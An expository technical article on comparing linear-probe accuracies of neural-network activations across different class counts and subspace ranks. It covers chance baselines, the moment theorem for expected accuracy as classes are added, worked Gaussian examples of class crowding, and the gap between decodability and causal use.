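# Comparing neural-network probes across different numbers of classes: chance levels, small subspaces and reporting

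## What a probe's accuracy measures, and what it is compared with

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether a property of the input can be easily read from them. The result is usually a single accuracy figure, and the figures for different probes often can't be ranked directly. In a made-up example, two probes read from the same layer of a language model. One tells past-tense sentences from present-tense ones and is right 75% of the time. The other sorts sentences into eleven topics and is right 45% of the time. If all labels are equally common, a guesser who never sees the activations gets 50% on tense and about 9% on topic. The topic probe beats the guesser by more percentage points (36 against 25), but the tense probe removes a larger share of the guesser's errors (50% against about 40%).

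Even a single probe result is hard to interpret. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The score depends on the probe, the data used to train and test it, the network being probed, and that network's training data, so it means little without something to compare it with.

### Activations and the residual stream

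A neural network transforms its input in stages, called layers. For any given input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a vector $h$ with $d$ entries or as a point in a $d$-dimensional space. In a transformer, the architecture behind present-day language models, there is one such vector for every position in the text, and each layer adds to it instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, with some details left out, as

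$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell,$$

where the attention term brings in information from other positions and the MLP term (a small network inside the layer) transforms what is already at this one. This running sum is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

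Because the stream is a sum, its vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer, which makes layers easier to compare. For the same reason, information added by an early layer can remain in the stream long after the last layer that uses it.

### Training and testing a linear probe

The researcher runs the network over a set of labelled inputs and records $h$ at a chosen layer. From then on the network is frozen. If the property has $K$ possible labels, the probe has one weight vector $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for each of them, and it computes a score $s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$ per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

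$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constants, to make the correct labels probable. The probe answers with the class that has the highest score. Its accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out inputs, which are not used in training.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) is an early description of the method. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting what they measure. They prefer to measure error on held-out data rather than on the training data, and they warn that a probe with too many features can overfit, which would make its readings meaningless.

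A linear probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear rule can extract the property, not how much information the layer contains about it. Information about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next, yet Alain and Bengio found that deeper layers gave better probe results. They compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person who needs to escape the lion.

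In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B long strings of numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean was one of nine values, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. At each layer they trained one nine-class softmax probe to predict the mean, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Test accuracy ranged from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15, compared with 0.11 for random guessing among nine equally common labels.

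A softmax probe makes the classes compete for a single answer. The alternative is to train $K$ separate two-way probes, each of which decides whether an example belongs to one class or to any of the rest. Their accuracies live on a different scale. With eleven equally common classes, a one-against-the-rest probe that always answers "no" is right ten times out of eleven, or 91% of the time. An average of 91% over eleven such probes can therefore mean nothing at all, while 45% from one eleven-way softmax probe is about five times what guessing would give. (Taking the class whose two-way probe gives the highest score turns the set back into an eleven-way classifier, and its accuracy then belongs beside the softmax figure.)

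Some studies train one multiclass probe but score it separately for each class, which is easy to confuse with training a separate probe for each class. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores its probes this way, treating each class in turn as positive and all others as negative. For the class labelled "never", one of its probes reached an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.986 at the first layer, compared with 0.929 for the baseline in the same table.

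### Restricting a probe to a subspace

So far the probe has used all $d$ entries of the activation vector $h$. Researchers often want to know whether some small part of the activation space carries the property. To test this, they pick $r$ directions, arrange them as the columns of a matrix $V$ with $d$ rows, and replace each $h$ with $z = V^\top h$, which has only $r$ entries. This is projection onto a subspace of rank $r$ (strictly, $z$ holds the coordinates of the projection when the directions are perpendicular and of unit length). They then train a softmax probe on $z$ as before, and the probe cannot use any part of $h$ that lies outside the subspace.

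Many studies take the directions from principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, without using labels. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran probes of this kind on frozen image networks over a range of ranks. The differences between classes lay almost entirely along the highest-variance directions, and were concentrated in fewer of them than the variance was. In ResNet-18, the first 60 components accounted for 70.8% of the variance, but the first 40 accounted for 98.9% of the measured separation between the average activations of ten image classes.

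The directions can also be chosen using the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang limited the probe's weight matrix to a low rank, so training determined which few directions to keep. Their linear part-of-speech probe scored 97.2% with default settings and 97.0% at rank 10. Ten directions chosen using the labels are not equivalent to the ten with the most variance, so a report of "rank 10" is incomplete without an explanation of how the directions were chosen.

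The directions for a low-rank probe can also come from another method. *Verbalizable Representations* derives one direction for each word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary, from the average effect of an activation on the model's tendency to produce that token. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, and together they may span the whole space, so a low-rank probe needs a subset of them. Directions can also come from a previously trained probe. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses subspaces from $k$-class probes and notes that their rank is at most $k-1$. This is because adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the softmax output unchanged, so only the differences between the classes' weights matter. A two-class probe therefore supplies one direction, and an eleven-class probe supplies up to ten.

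### What moves accuracy while the network stays the same

The number of classes is the most visible reason that accuracies on different probing tasks are hard to compare. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks for sentence representations. Six have two classes, and the other four have 6, 8, 20 and 1,000. Always giving the most frequent answer scored 50% on the two-class tasks, 5% on the 20-class task and 0.5% on the 1,000-class task. Experimenters often choose the number of classes themselves. Conneau and colleagues divided sentence length into six bins and used eight values of tree depth (how deeply phrases nest inside one another), whereas *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) uses three classes for each.

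The number of classes determines the accuracy of uniform guessing, but a task with more classes is not always harder. In the 1,000-class task, which is to identify which of a thousand words a sentence contains, a simple word-frequency classifier with no neural encoder scored 97.8%. The same classifier scored 50.5% on a two-class task, which is to detect whether the two halves of a sentence have been swapped.

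Label frequencies also affect the baseline. If nine examples in ten share a label, always guessing that label gives 90% accuracy. Even data described as balanced can be uneven. Conneau and colleagues say their sets have equal numbers per class, which would put the majority score at 16.7% for six classes and 12.5% for eight, but they report 20.0% and 17.9%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports baselines that depend on the position in the sequence, at 0.500, 0.242 and 0.177 for its three tasks. The third task uses S₃, the group of the six ways to reorder three objects, for which a uniform guess would give 0.167.

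A probe's accuracy also depends on its rank. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) kept only the strongest $k$ directions of a trained linear probe's weight matrix. The probe scored 85% at $k = 80$ and 99% at $k = 120$, though the network was the same. The accuracy lost at low rank varies a great deal, however. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), reducing the activations to their first 64 principal components made almost no difference to a probe built from the difference between two class averages. Such a probe needs only one direction, and that direction lay almost entirely within those 64 components.

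### Which comparisons suffer

| What is compared | Class count | Label frequencies | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two properties at one layer | usually differs | usually differ | same if both probes read the same subspace |
| Two layers, one label set | same | same | same in a full residual stream; differs where layers differ in width |
| Two subspaces, one label set | same | same | differs unless the researcher matches it |
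| Two models, one label set | same | same if both get the same examples | differs with the models' width |

Comparing one property with another, as in the opening example, is the worst case. Using the same rank for both does not solve the problem, because a small subspace can reduce accuracy more for a many-class property than for a two-class one. Significance testing is also harder. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that McNemar's test, a standard way to check whether two classifiers really differ, needs paired data and so does not cover comparisons across probing tasks.

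Comparing layers on one fixed label set is much safer. The number of classes, the test examples and their labels are the same at every layer, so a guesser that ignores the activations gets the same score at each one. Correcting for that score would shift or stretch all the layers' results in the same way and could not change their order. The rise from 0.87 to 0.99 in Sarfati and colleagues' probes therefore needs no adjustment to count as a rise.

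Rank can still confound comparisons between layers. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image network, using one number per channel, and the number of channels grows from 256 in the early blocks to 2,048 in the last. Validation error fell from 0.94 to 0.31 over those blocks, so some of the improvement might come from the extra numbers. Width cannot explain all of it, because the error fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six successive blocks with 1,024 channels each. The error then falls to 0.41 where the width doubles to 2,048, and the probe results alone cannot separate the effects of depth and width at that step.

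Probe accuracies from subspaces of different rank are hard to compare, because the larger subspace gives the probe more directions with which to separate the classes, whatever those directions encode. The usual remedy is to compare each subspace with randomly drawn subspaces of the same rank.

A probe's rank can change which of two models scores higher. Wang and Zhang trained probes on ten image classes after giving 40% of the training examples a wrong label. With all features available, ResNet-18 (512 features) scored 64.0% and EfficientNet-B0 (1,280 features) scored 49.0%. When each probe used its best number of principal components, roughly 40 for ResNet-18 and 60 for EfficientNet-B0, the scores were 76.7% and 85.0%. ResNet-18 had led by 15 points because EfficientNet-B0's extra features gave its probe more room to fit the wrong labels. This is an extreme setting, and with clean labels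 EfficientNet-B0 led with all features, 88.8% to 82.6%. With the wrong labels included, tuning the penalty on large weights also put EfficientNet-B0 ahead without reducing the rank.

### Decodable does not mean used

If a probe still does well after all these adjustments, the property is decodable from the activations, but this doesn't show whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues consider it appropriate to use a probe to compare layers, but not to claim that the model relies on the property.

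Testing for use takes an intervention. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the representations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. For a two-class probe with weight vector $w$, the basic step is to subtract from $h$ its component along $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

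The method trains a probe to read a property, removes the information the probe uses, and repeats this with new probes to remove what earlier rounds missed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

Newer work on quite different networks supports the same conclusion. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found many task variables decodable in a recurrent puzzle-solving network, but deleting their directions had either weak effects or effects similar to those of random controls. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into separate features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both measures flipped the output far more often than deleting an equal number that ranked high only on probe weight.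 Some of the features a probe uses therefore do affect the model's behaviour, but the probe's weights do not show which ones.

A null result from deletion also needs careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues note that the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer another way.

Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent either. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats it as weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear rule fails at the location tested. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the prediction. The researchers copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the predicted count changed. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors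 at the objects' positions, but swapping those vectors no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the swap changed predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

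## How accuracy falls as classes are added

The number of classes affects a probe's accuracy even when a study claims only that a property is decodable. A softmax probe labels an example correctly only if the true class scores higher than every other class. Suppose a probe with three topics correctly labels a sentence about tennis, with scores of 3.1 for "sport", 2.4 for "music" and 0.7 for "law". If the researcher adds a fourth topic, "health", and the sentence scores 3.3 for it, the label becomes wrong, although the activations and the first three scores have not changed. As long as the old scores stay fixed, adding a class can make a correct label wrong but cannot make a wrong label correct.

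Adding a class can still raise accuracy over the whole test set, because the new class's examples may be easy to classify. On average, though, accuracy falls, and a theorem describes how fast.

### The chance of beating one random competitor

Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2018), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, start from a large population of possible classes, such as all the people whose faces a system might have to recognise. An experimenter draws $k$ classes from it at random, takes the same number of test examples from each, and labels each example with the highest-scoring class. Zheng and colleagues require the classifier to be marginal, meaning that the score for a class does not depend on which other classes were drawn. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest average activation is marginal, because a class's average depends only on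 its own examples.

Take one test example and the score of its true class. Let $U$ be the probability that this score beats the score of a single competitor drawn at random from the population. An easy example might have $U = 0.999$ and an ambiguous one $U = 0.6$. With $k$ classes there are $k-1$ competitors. They are independent draws, so the true class beats all of them with probability $U^{k-1}$. Averaging over examples gives the expected accuracy:

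$$A_k = \mathbb{E}\left[U^{k-1}\right].$$

Expected accuracy with $k$ classes is the average of $U^{k-1}$, which is called the $(k-1)$th moment of $U$. The theorem assumes that scores never tie, but any ties can be broken at random. The distribution of $U$ depends on the activations, the classifier and the population of classes, but not on $k$, which appears only in the exponent.

With two classes, expected accuracy is the average of $U$, but that average isn't enough to predict accuracy with more classes. Suppose one probe has $U = 0.9$ on every example, while another has $U = 1$ on half the examples and $U = 0.8$ on the other half. Both score 90% with two classes. With ten classes, the first scores $0.9^9$, or 39%, and the second scores 57%, because it always classifies the examples with $U = 1$ correctly.

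Zheng and colleagues state the theorem in a different form. They define $D(u)$ as the share of examples with $U \le u$ and call it the discriminability function. To get from one form to the other, write the power as an integral,

$$U^{k-1} = \int_0^U (k-1)\,u^{k-2}\,du,$$

and average over examples. A given value of $u$ contributes only for the examples whose $U$ exceeds it, and their share is $1 - D(u)$. Since $(k-1)u^{k-2}$ integrates to 1 over the interval from 0 to 1,

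$$A_k = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - D(u)\bigr)(k-1)\,u^{k-2}\,du = 1 - (k-1)\int_0^1 D(u)\,u^{k-2}\,du.$$

This form makes it easier to see which examples matter. For two classes, the weight $(k-1)u^{k-2}$ is the same for every $u$. For 100 classes, more than 99% of the weight lies above $u = 0.95$. If better activations raise an example's $U$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the two-class score rises but the 100-class score barely changes, because $0.8^{99}$ is practically zero.

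An ROC curve normally shows how well a score separates the examples of one class from all other examples. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, instead fix an example and compare the score of its correct class with the scores of the incorrect classes. The area under the resulting curve, averaged over examples, equals the two-class accuracy $A_2$.

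### One representation, three class counts

If the activations carry no information about the class, the true class's score is just one more random draw. $U$ is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and

$$A_k = \int_0^1 u^{k-1}\,du = \frac{1}{k},$$

which is what uniform guessing scores. A classifier can do worse than this. Bleakley and Ramdas (2026), in *Extreme classification*, construct two different classes for which a nearest-neighbour rule with one labelled example per class is right only 49.173% of the time.

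Now suppose the activations are informative and $U$ has density $9u^8$, so that most examples have a $U$ close to 1. Then

$$A_k = \int_0^1 u^{k-1}\cdot 9u^8\,du = \frac{9}{k+8}.$$

| Classes | Accuracy | Chance ($1/k$) | Accuracy ÷ chance | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 8.3% | 1% | 8.3 | 0.07 |

The last column is $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. It equals 0 at chance and 1 when every answer is right. In this example it simplifies to $8/(k+8)$, which falls towards zero as classes are added. The ratio of accuracy to chance, $a/c$, is $9k/(k+8)$, which rises towards 9.

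All three rows come from the same activations and scoring rule. A researcher who reports the ratio would conclude that the property is easiest to read in the 100-class task, while one who reports chance-corrected accuracy would conclude the opposite. Dividing by chance and subtracting it are both reasonable, but neither removes the effect of class count here. A later section covers how to choose between these and other scores.

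Real data need not follow the convenient density $9u^8$. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016) prove in *How many faces can be recognized?*, an earlier paper on the same problem, that any distribution of $U$ on the interval from 0 to 1 can arise from some combination of classes and classifier. They get a restriction only for the best possible classifier, which knows the true distribution of each class. For that classifier, the density of $U$ never decreases as $u$ grows. Both examples above meet this condition, as do many other densities, so the theorem alone is not enough to convert accuracy at one number of classes to accuracy at another.

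### Classes on a line

To illustrate the theorem, Zheng and colleagues use a toy model in which each class is a number $y$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. An example of that class is a number $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\rho y$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between class and example. In the main case, they set $\rho = 0.7$, draw between two and ten classes at a time, and calculate the accuracy of the best classifier, which picks the class whose mean is nearest to $x$.

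For two classes the average accuracy in this model is

$$A_2 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}},$$

which is 69% at $\rho = 0.7$ and 81% at $\rho = 0.9$. For ten classes at $\rho = 0.7$ it is about 22%. The examples are as noisy as before, but ten classes now share a stretch of line that two had to themselves. (With more dimensions they could spread out in other directions, which is where the rank of a subspace comes in.)

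These are averages over random draws of classes, and single draws differ a lot. With two classes, the classifier is right 52% of the time if they lie 0.1 apart and 84% of the time if they lie 2 apart.

The same model shows how much the choice of an added class matters. Start with classes at −1 and +1, which gives 84%, and add a third:

| Position of the third class | Accuracy with three classes |
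|---|---|
| 0, between the other two | 58% |
| 3, as far from +1 as −1 is | 78% |
| 6, far from both | 89% |

Adding a third class between the other two cuts accuracy from 84% to 58%, because it is easily confused with both. Adding a distant class raises overall accuracy, because it is almost never confused with the others and nearly all its examples are classified correctly. Chance is 33% in all three cases, so a correction based on chance alone cannot explain the range from 58% to 89%.

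### From 1,750 photographs to billions

The idea of raising $U$ to a power is older than the theorem. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to work out which photograph a person was looking at. Each candidate photograph is a class, so adding candidates makes the task harder. According to *How many faces can be recognized?*, the classifier picked the right photograph out of 1,750 more than 75% of the time, and Kay and colleagues estimated that accuracy would not drop below 10% until there were about $10^{9.5}$ photographs, or roughly three billion.

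Their method, as Zheng and colleagues reconstruct it, estimates $U$ separately for each test example. It smooths the scores of all the wrong candidates into a continuous distribution and finds the share of that distribution below the right candidate's score. It then raises this share to the power $k-1$ and averages over examples. Slavutsky and Benjamini later proved that this method targets the same quantity as the formula with $D(u)$, though the two estimate it differently.

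The smoothing is essential because, without it, any example whose true class beat every observed competitor would get $U = 1$, and the method would predict a correct answer for it however many candidates were added. Zheng and colleagues note that smoothing tends to make the estimated $U$ too low, while raising a noisy estimate to a high power tends to make the result too high. The amount of smoothing determines which error is larger.

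An extrapolation to three billion candidates depends heavily on this step. With 1,750 photographs, each right answer meets 1,749 competitors, and a count of wins cannot distinguish $U = 0.9999$ from $U = 0.999999999$. Against three billion competitors, the first value gives practically no chance of success and the second gives about 5%. Only the assumed shape of the smoothed distribution can separate these cases, so the estimate is better read as a sign that accuracy fell slowly over the range tested than as a prediction for billions of images.

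Measured accuracy can fall slowly as classes are added. In *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model*, another fMRI study, accuracy fell from about 38% with 45 randomly selected candidate photographs to about 29% with 200, while chance fell from 2.2% to 0.5%. A curve of the same family as $9/(k+8)$, fitted to the 38%, would have predicted 12% at 200. Accuracy probably fell more slowly because $U$ varied more between images than the curve allows, with some responses matching the right photograph so well that more candidates made little difference, and others already failing with 45.

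### Tests on faces and written characters

Zheng and colleagues tested extrapolation on a face-recognition task that, much like a probing experiment, applied a simple rule to the output of a frozen network. They used 1,672 people from the public collection *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, each with at least two photographs. A pretrained network, OpenFace, turned each photograph into 128 numbers. For each person, one photograph was the labelled example and another was the test. The classifier chose the person whose labelled photograph was nearest to the test photograph. Because the network was already trained, adding a person did not change anyone else's scores, so the classifier was marginal.

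They then drew 100, 200 or 400 of these people at random, predicted the accuracy for all 1,672, and compared the prediction with the measured value. Their own method, which estimates $D(u)$ from the accuracies on smaller sets of classes, had a root-mean-square error of 11.3 percentage points with 100 people and 5.0 with 400. Kay and colleagues' method, with the better of two smoothing rules, had errors of 5.3 and 2.4 points. The ranking was often reversed in simulations with normally distributed data, so the test does not settle which estimator to prefer. But it shows that a prediction for four times as many classes can be within a few points of the measured accuracy when the classes are drawn at random.

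Some of the error comes from which classes are drawn first. Slavutsky and Benjamini, who ran similar tests on faces, the 100 image classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset and Kay and colleagues' brain scans, call the selection of the initial classes a considerable source of noise. If those classes are unusually easy to tell apart, the data contain little evidence of it.

A second kind of test used optical character recognition in Telugu, an Indian script with more than 400 glyphs (distinct character shapes). *How many faces can be recognized?* gives the measured accuracy of five classifiers on 20 characters and on 400:

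| Classifier | 20 classes | 400 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.4% | 59.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.7% | 60.1% |
| Multinomial logistic regression | 92.2% | 71.1% |
| Support vector machine | 86.0% | 54.5% |

Nearest neighbours ranked second with 20 classes and fourth with 400. Logistic regression trailed naive Bayes by 2.5 points with 20 classes but led it by 11 with 400. Correcting for chance would not change either ranking, just as it does not change the ranking of layers compared on one label set. A ranking at one class count may therefore not hold at another, even on the same kind of data.

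### Where probing tasks depart from the theorem

Researchers rarely choose labels at random. Zheng and colleagues give the example of Caltech-256, an image dataset whose categories came from keywords that students proposed. They treat random sampling as an approximation. The 2016 paper explains that without random sampling, the existing classes could all be well separated while the new ones are nearly impossible to tell apart, or the reverse, and no amount of data on the existing classes would reveal this.

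Many probing tasks also get more classes by dividing a scale more finely. Sarfati and colleagues' nine-class probe distinguished means spaced 50 apart. A spacing of 25 would give 17 classes over the same range, with each added class halfway between two existing ones, like the third class at 0 in the toy model. Accuracy would probably fall faster than the theorem predicts from nine classes, because every added class would be close to existing ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for label sets made by splitting larger categories into smaller ones.

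Some properties have no larger set of classes to draw from. A researcher with eleven topics can estimate how well the probe would do on two of them, for instance by averaging over pairs, but English does not have nine more tenses to add to past and present. For the tense and topic probes that opened the discussion, a researcher can therefore only extrapolate from eleven topics down to two.

The usual softmax probe breaks the other main assumption, that the classifier is marginal. It is a form of multinomial logistic regression, which Zheng and colleagues list as non-marginal. Training fits the weights for all classes together, so adding a class changes the weights and scores of the existing ones. The probability that an example's correct class outscores a given wrong class is therefore not fixed as $k$ grows.

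The practical effect of this seems to depend on how far one extrapolates. In the Telugu test, logistic regression had a measured accuracy of 71.1% on 400 characters. Zheng and colleagues' method predicted 72.1% when extrapolating from 100 characters and 88.2% when extrapolating from 20. Slavutsky and Benjamini also mention good preliminary results with logistic regression but give no figures.

The 2016 methods worked less well for neural networks trained from scratch on each set of classes. For the deep network in the Telugu test, the plain 20-class accuracy predicted the 400-class accuracy better than any of the three extrapolations did. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that such a network can learn better features when it sees more classes, which offsets some of the added competition. A probe can adapt its weights to a new class but cannot improve its input features, because the network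 underneath it is frozen. A softmax probe should therefore follow the theorem more closely than a fully trained network does. For a language model's activations this is still a reasonable guess, because the tests behind it used images, characters and brain scans.

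## Why a small subspace penalises many-class properties more

Adding classes lowers accuracy because each example can be mistaken for more wrong classes. Restricting the probe to a small subspace lowers many-class accuracy further, because the classes have fewer directions in which to differ. They tend to lie closer together, so the same amount of noise causes more errors. Two classes need only one direction, so a two-class property can keep all its accuracy in a subspace where an eleven-class property loses most of it.

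### How many directions K classes can use

Let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ be the average activations of the $K$ classes, or class means. Any difference between two of them is a combination of differences from the last one:

$$\mu_j - \mu_k = (\mu_j - \mu_K) - (\mu_k - \mu_K).$$

The differences between $K$ class means span at most $K-1$ dimensions, however wide the layer is, because every difference is a combination of the $K-1$ vectors $\mu_k - \mu_K$ with $k < K$. Two means differ along one direction, while the differences between eleven means can span up to ten dimensions, or only one if the means lie on a straight line.

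The same limit applies to a trained probe's weights. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves that projecting an activation onto the space spanned by the vectors $w_j - w_K$ leaves every difference between two scores unchanged, so the predicted class stays the same.

The subspace that a probe uses can differ from the one that contains the class means. Suppose the noise around each mean is normal, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in every class. The best linear probe then has weight vectors $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$, which give less weight to noisy directions. It may even use a direction along which the means are identical, if the noise there is correlated with noise elsewhere and can help cancel it. The worked examples below assume that the noise is equally strong in all directions and independent between them, so the two subspaces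 coincide.

### Fewer than K − 1 dimensions is not a hard ceiling

It is tempting to conclude that a probe with fewer than $K-1$ dimensions cannot separate $K$ classes. But a linear probe can separate any number of noiseless classes in two dimensions. Place the means evenly around a circle of radius 1, and let each class's weight vector equal its mean, with all constants at zero. An example of class $j$ then gets the score

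$$s_k = \mu_k \cdot \mu_j = \cos(\theta_k - \theta_j)$$

for class $k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle at which class $k$ sits. The score is 1 for the correct class and lower for every other class, so the probe is always right.

A probe with a constant term for each class can separate $K$ classes even in one dimension. If the classes are at positions $m_1, \dots, m_K$ on a line, the score $s_k = m_k x - m_k^2/2$ is highest for the class nearest to $x$. Separate two-way probes, one for each class, are more limited because a single threshold on a line cannot separate a middle class from its neighbours on both sides. If the classes lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest.

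The correct score's lead over the runner-up shrinks as classes are added to the circle, from 2 with two classes to about 0.16 with eleven and about 0.002 with a hundred. A probe with noiseless inputs would still get everything right, but real activations vary within each class, so a small lead makes errors likely.

### Crowding at a fixed level of noise

Suppose $K$ equally common classes are evenly spaced along a line of length 2, with one at each end, so neighbouring classes are $\Delta = 2/(K-1)$ apart. Each example is its class's position plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. The best classifier picks the class nearest to the example, so its boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring classes.

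An example from a class at either end is misclassified only if noise moves it more than $\Delta/2$ towards its one neighbour. It is classified correctly with probability

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A class in the middle can lose examples on both sides, so its accuracy is $2p - 1$. Averaging over the two end classes and the $K-2$ middle classes gives

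$$a = \frac{2p + (K-2)(2p-1)}{K}.$$

With more dimensions, the classes can all be the same distance apart. Three classes form an equilateral triangle in two dimensions, four form a regular tetrahedron in three, and $K$ form a shape called a regular simplex in $K-1$. To calculate the accuracy for a distance $D$, put each class on its own axis, $D/\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. The nearest class is then the one with the largest coordinate. The correct coordinate is $D/\sqrt{2}$ plus noise and the others are only noise, so

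$$a = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(z)\,\Phi\!\left(z + \frac{D}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)^{K-1} dz,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. (This has the same form as the moment formula for adding classes, with $\Phi(z + D/\sqrt{2}\sigma)$ in the role of $U$.) Setting $D = 2$ gives the right-hand half of the table.

| Classes | Accuracy on the line | Chance-corrected | Accuracy with all classes 2 apart | Chance-corrected |
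|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 50.6% | 0.38 | 92.8% | 0.91 |
| 11 | 23.5% | 0.16 | 86.7% | 0.85 |

Going from two classes to eleven lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points when every pair of classes stays 2 apart, and this drop comes from competition alone. On the line, the same change lowers accuracy by 74 points, because the spacing between neighbouring classes falls from 2 to 0.2 while the noise stays at 0.5.

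The comparison slightly favours the simplex, because eleven classes that are all 2 apart lie about 1.35 from their centre, whereas no class on the line is more than 1 from the line's centre. The next table removes that advantage by keeping all eleven classes within 1 of the centre.

| Arrangement of eleven classes | Dimensions | Accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally spaced on a line | 1 | 23.5% | 0.16 |
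| Equally spaced on a circle | 2 | 43% | 0.37 |
| All equally far apart | 10 | 69% | 0.66 |

Accuracy for two classes at opposite ends, a distance of 2 apart, is 97.7% whether the subspace has one, two or ten dimensions. For eleven classes, a second dimension nearly doubles the accuracy, and eight more dimensions raise it by another 26 percentage points. Both gains occur without stronger class differences or weaker noise.

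### Correcting for chance does not remove crowding

On the line, the chance-corrected accuracy has a simple form. Write $q = 2p - 1$ for the accuracy of a middle class, so that $2p = 1 + q$. The formula for overall accuracy becomes

$$a = \frac{1 + q + (K-2)q}{K} = \frac{1 + (K-1)q}{K}.$$

Chance is $c = 1/K$, because the classes are equally common. Subtracting it and dividing by $1 - c$ gives

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c} = \frac{(K-1)q/K}{(K-1)/K} = q = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

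The number of classes cancels out, leaving only the spacing relative to the noise. The correction would therefore work as intended if the line grew with the number of classes so that neighbours stayed 2 apart. Eleven classes would score 95.9% and two would score 97.7%, but both would have a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.95.

When the line has a fixed length, however, more classes mean a smaller $\Delta$, and the corrected score falls from 0.95 to 0.16. Both properties cover the same range with the same noise, so the lower score does not show that the network represents the eleven-class property much less clearly. The correction accounts for chance accuracy but not for the smaller distance between classes.

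### Which directions the subspace keeps

In a real network, unlike in the analysis so far, the class means have fixed positions, and a projection may place some of them on top of each other. For example, if we project the eleven classes that are all 2 apart in ten dimensions onto the direction from the first mean to the second, those two classes remain 2 apart. A probe that has to distinguish only those two still scores 97.7%. The other nine all land on the midpoint, where no probe can tell them apart. The best eleven-way accuracy is 21.5%, and it would be only 27% without any noise, because a probe can correctly label at most one of the nine coinciding classes.

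Principal component analysis is likely to keep directions that suit coarse distinctions, because it ranks directions by variance. Consider a direction that splits the examples evenly into two groups a distance $\delta$ apart. The difference between the groups contributes a variance of $\delta^2/4$. Now consider a direction that separates only two of $K$ equally common classes by the same distance and leaves the rest halfway between them. Its contribution is

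$$\frac{2}{K}\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{4}.$$

With eleven classes, that is less than a fifth as much. A direction that an eleven-way probe needs to separate one difficult pair of classes can therefore rank far down the list, behind directions unrelated to the property. This may help explain why Wang and Zhang needed about 40 principal components to capture nearly all the separation between ten class means, even though those means span at most nine dimensions.

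*LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) compares coarse and fine directions in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. It uses the text representations of 75 class names from five categories: dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings. For each principal component, it divides the average distance between classes from different categories by the average distance between classes in the same category. The ratio was 5.02 for the first component and averaged 1.62 over the next four.

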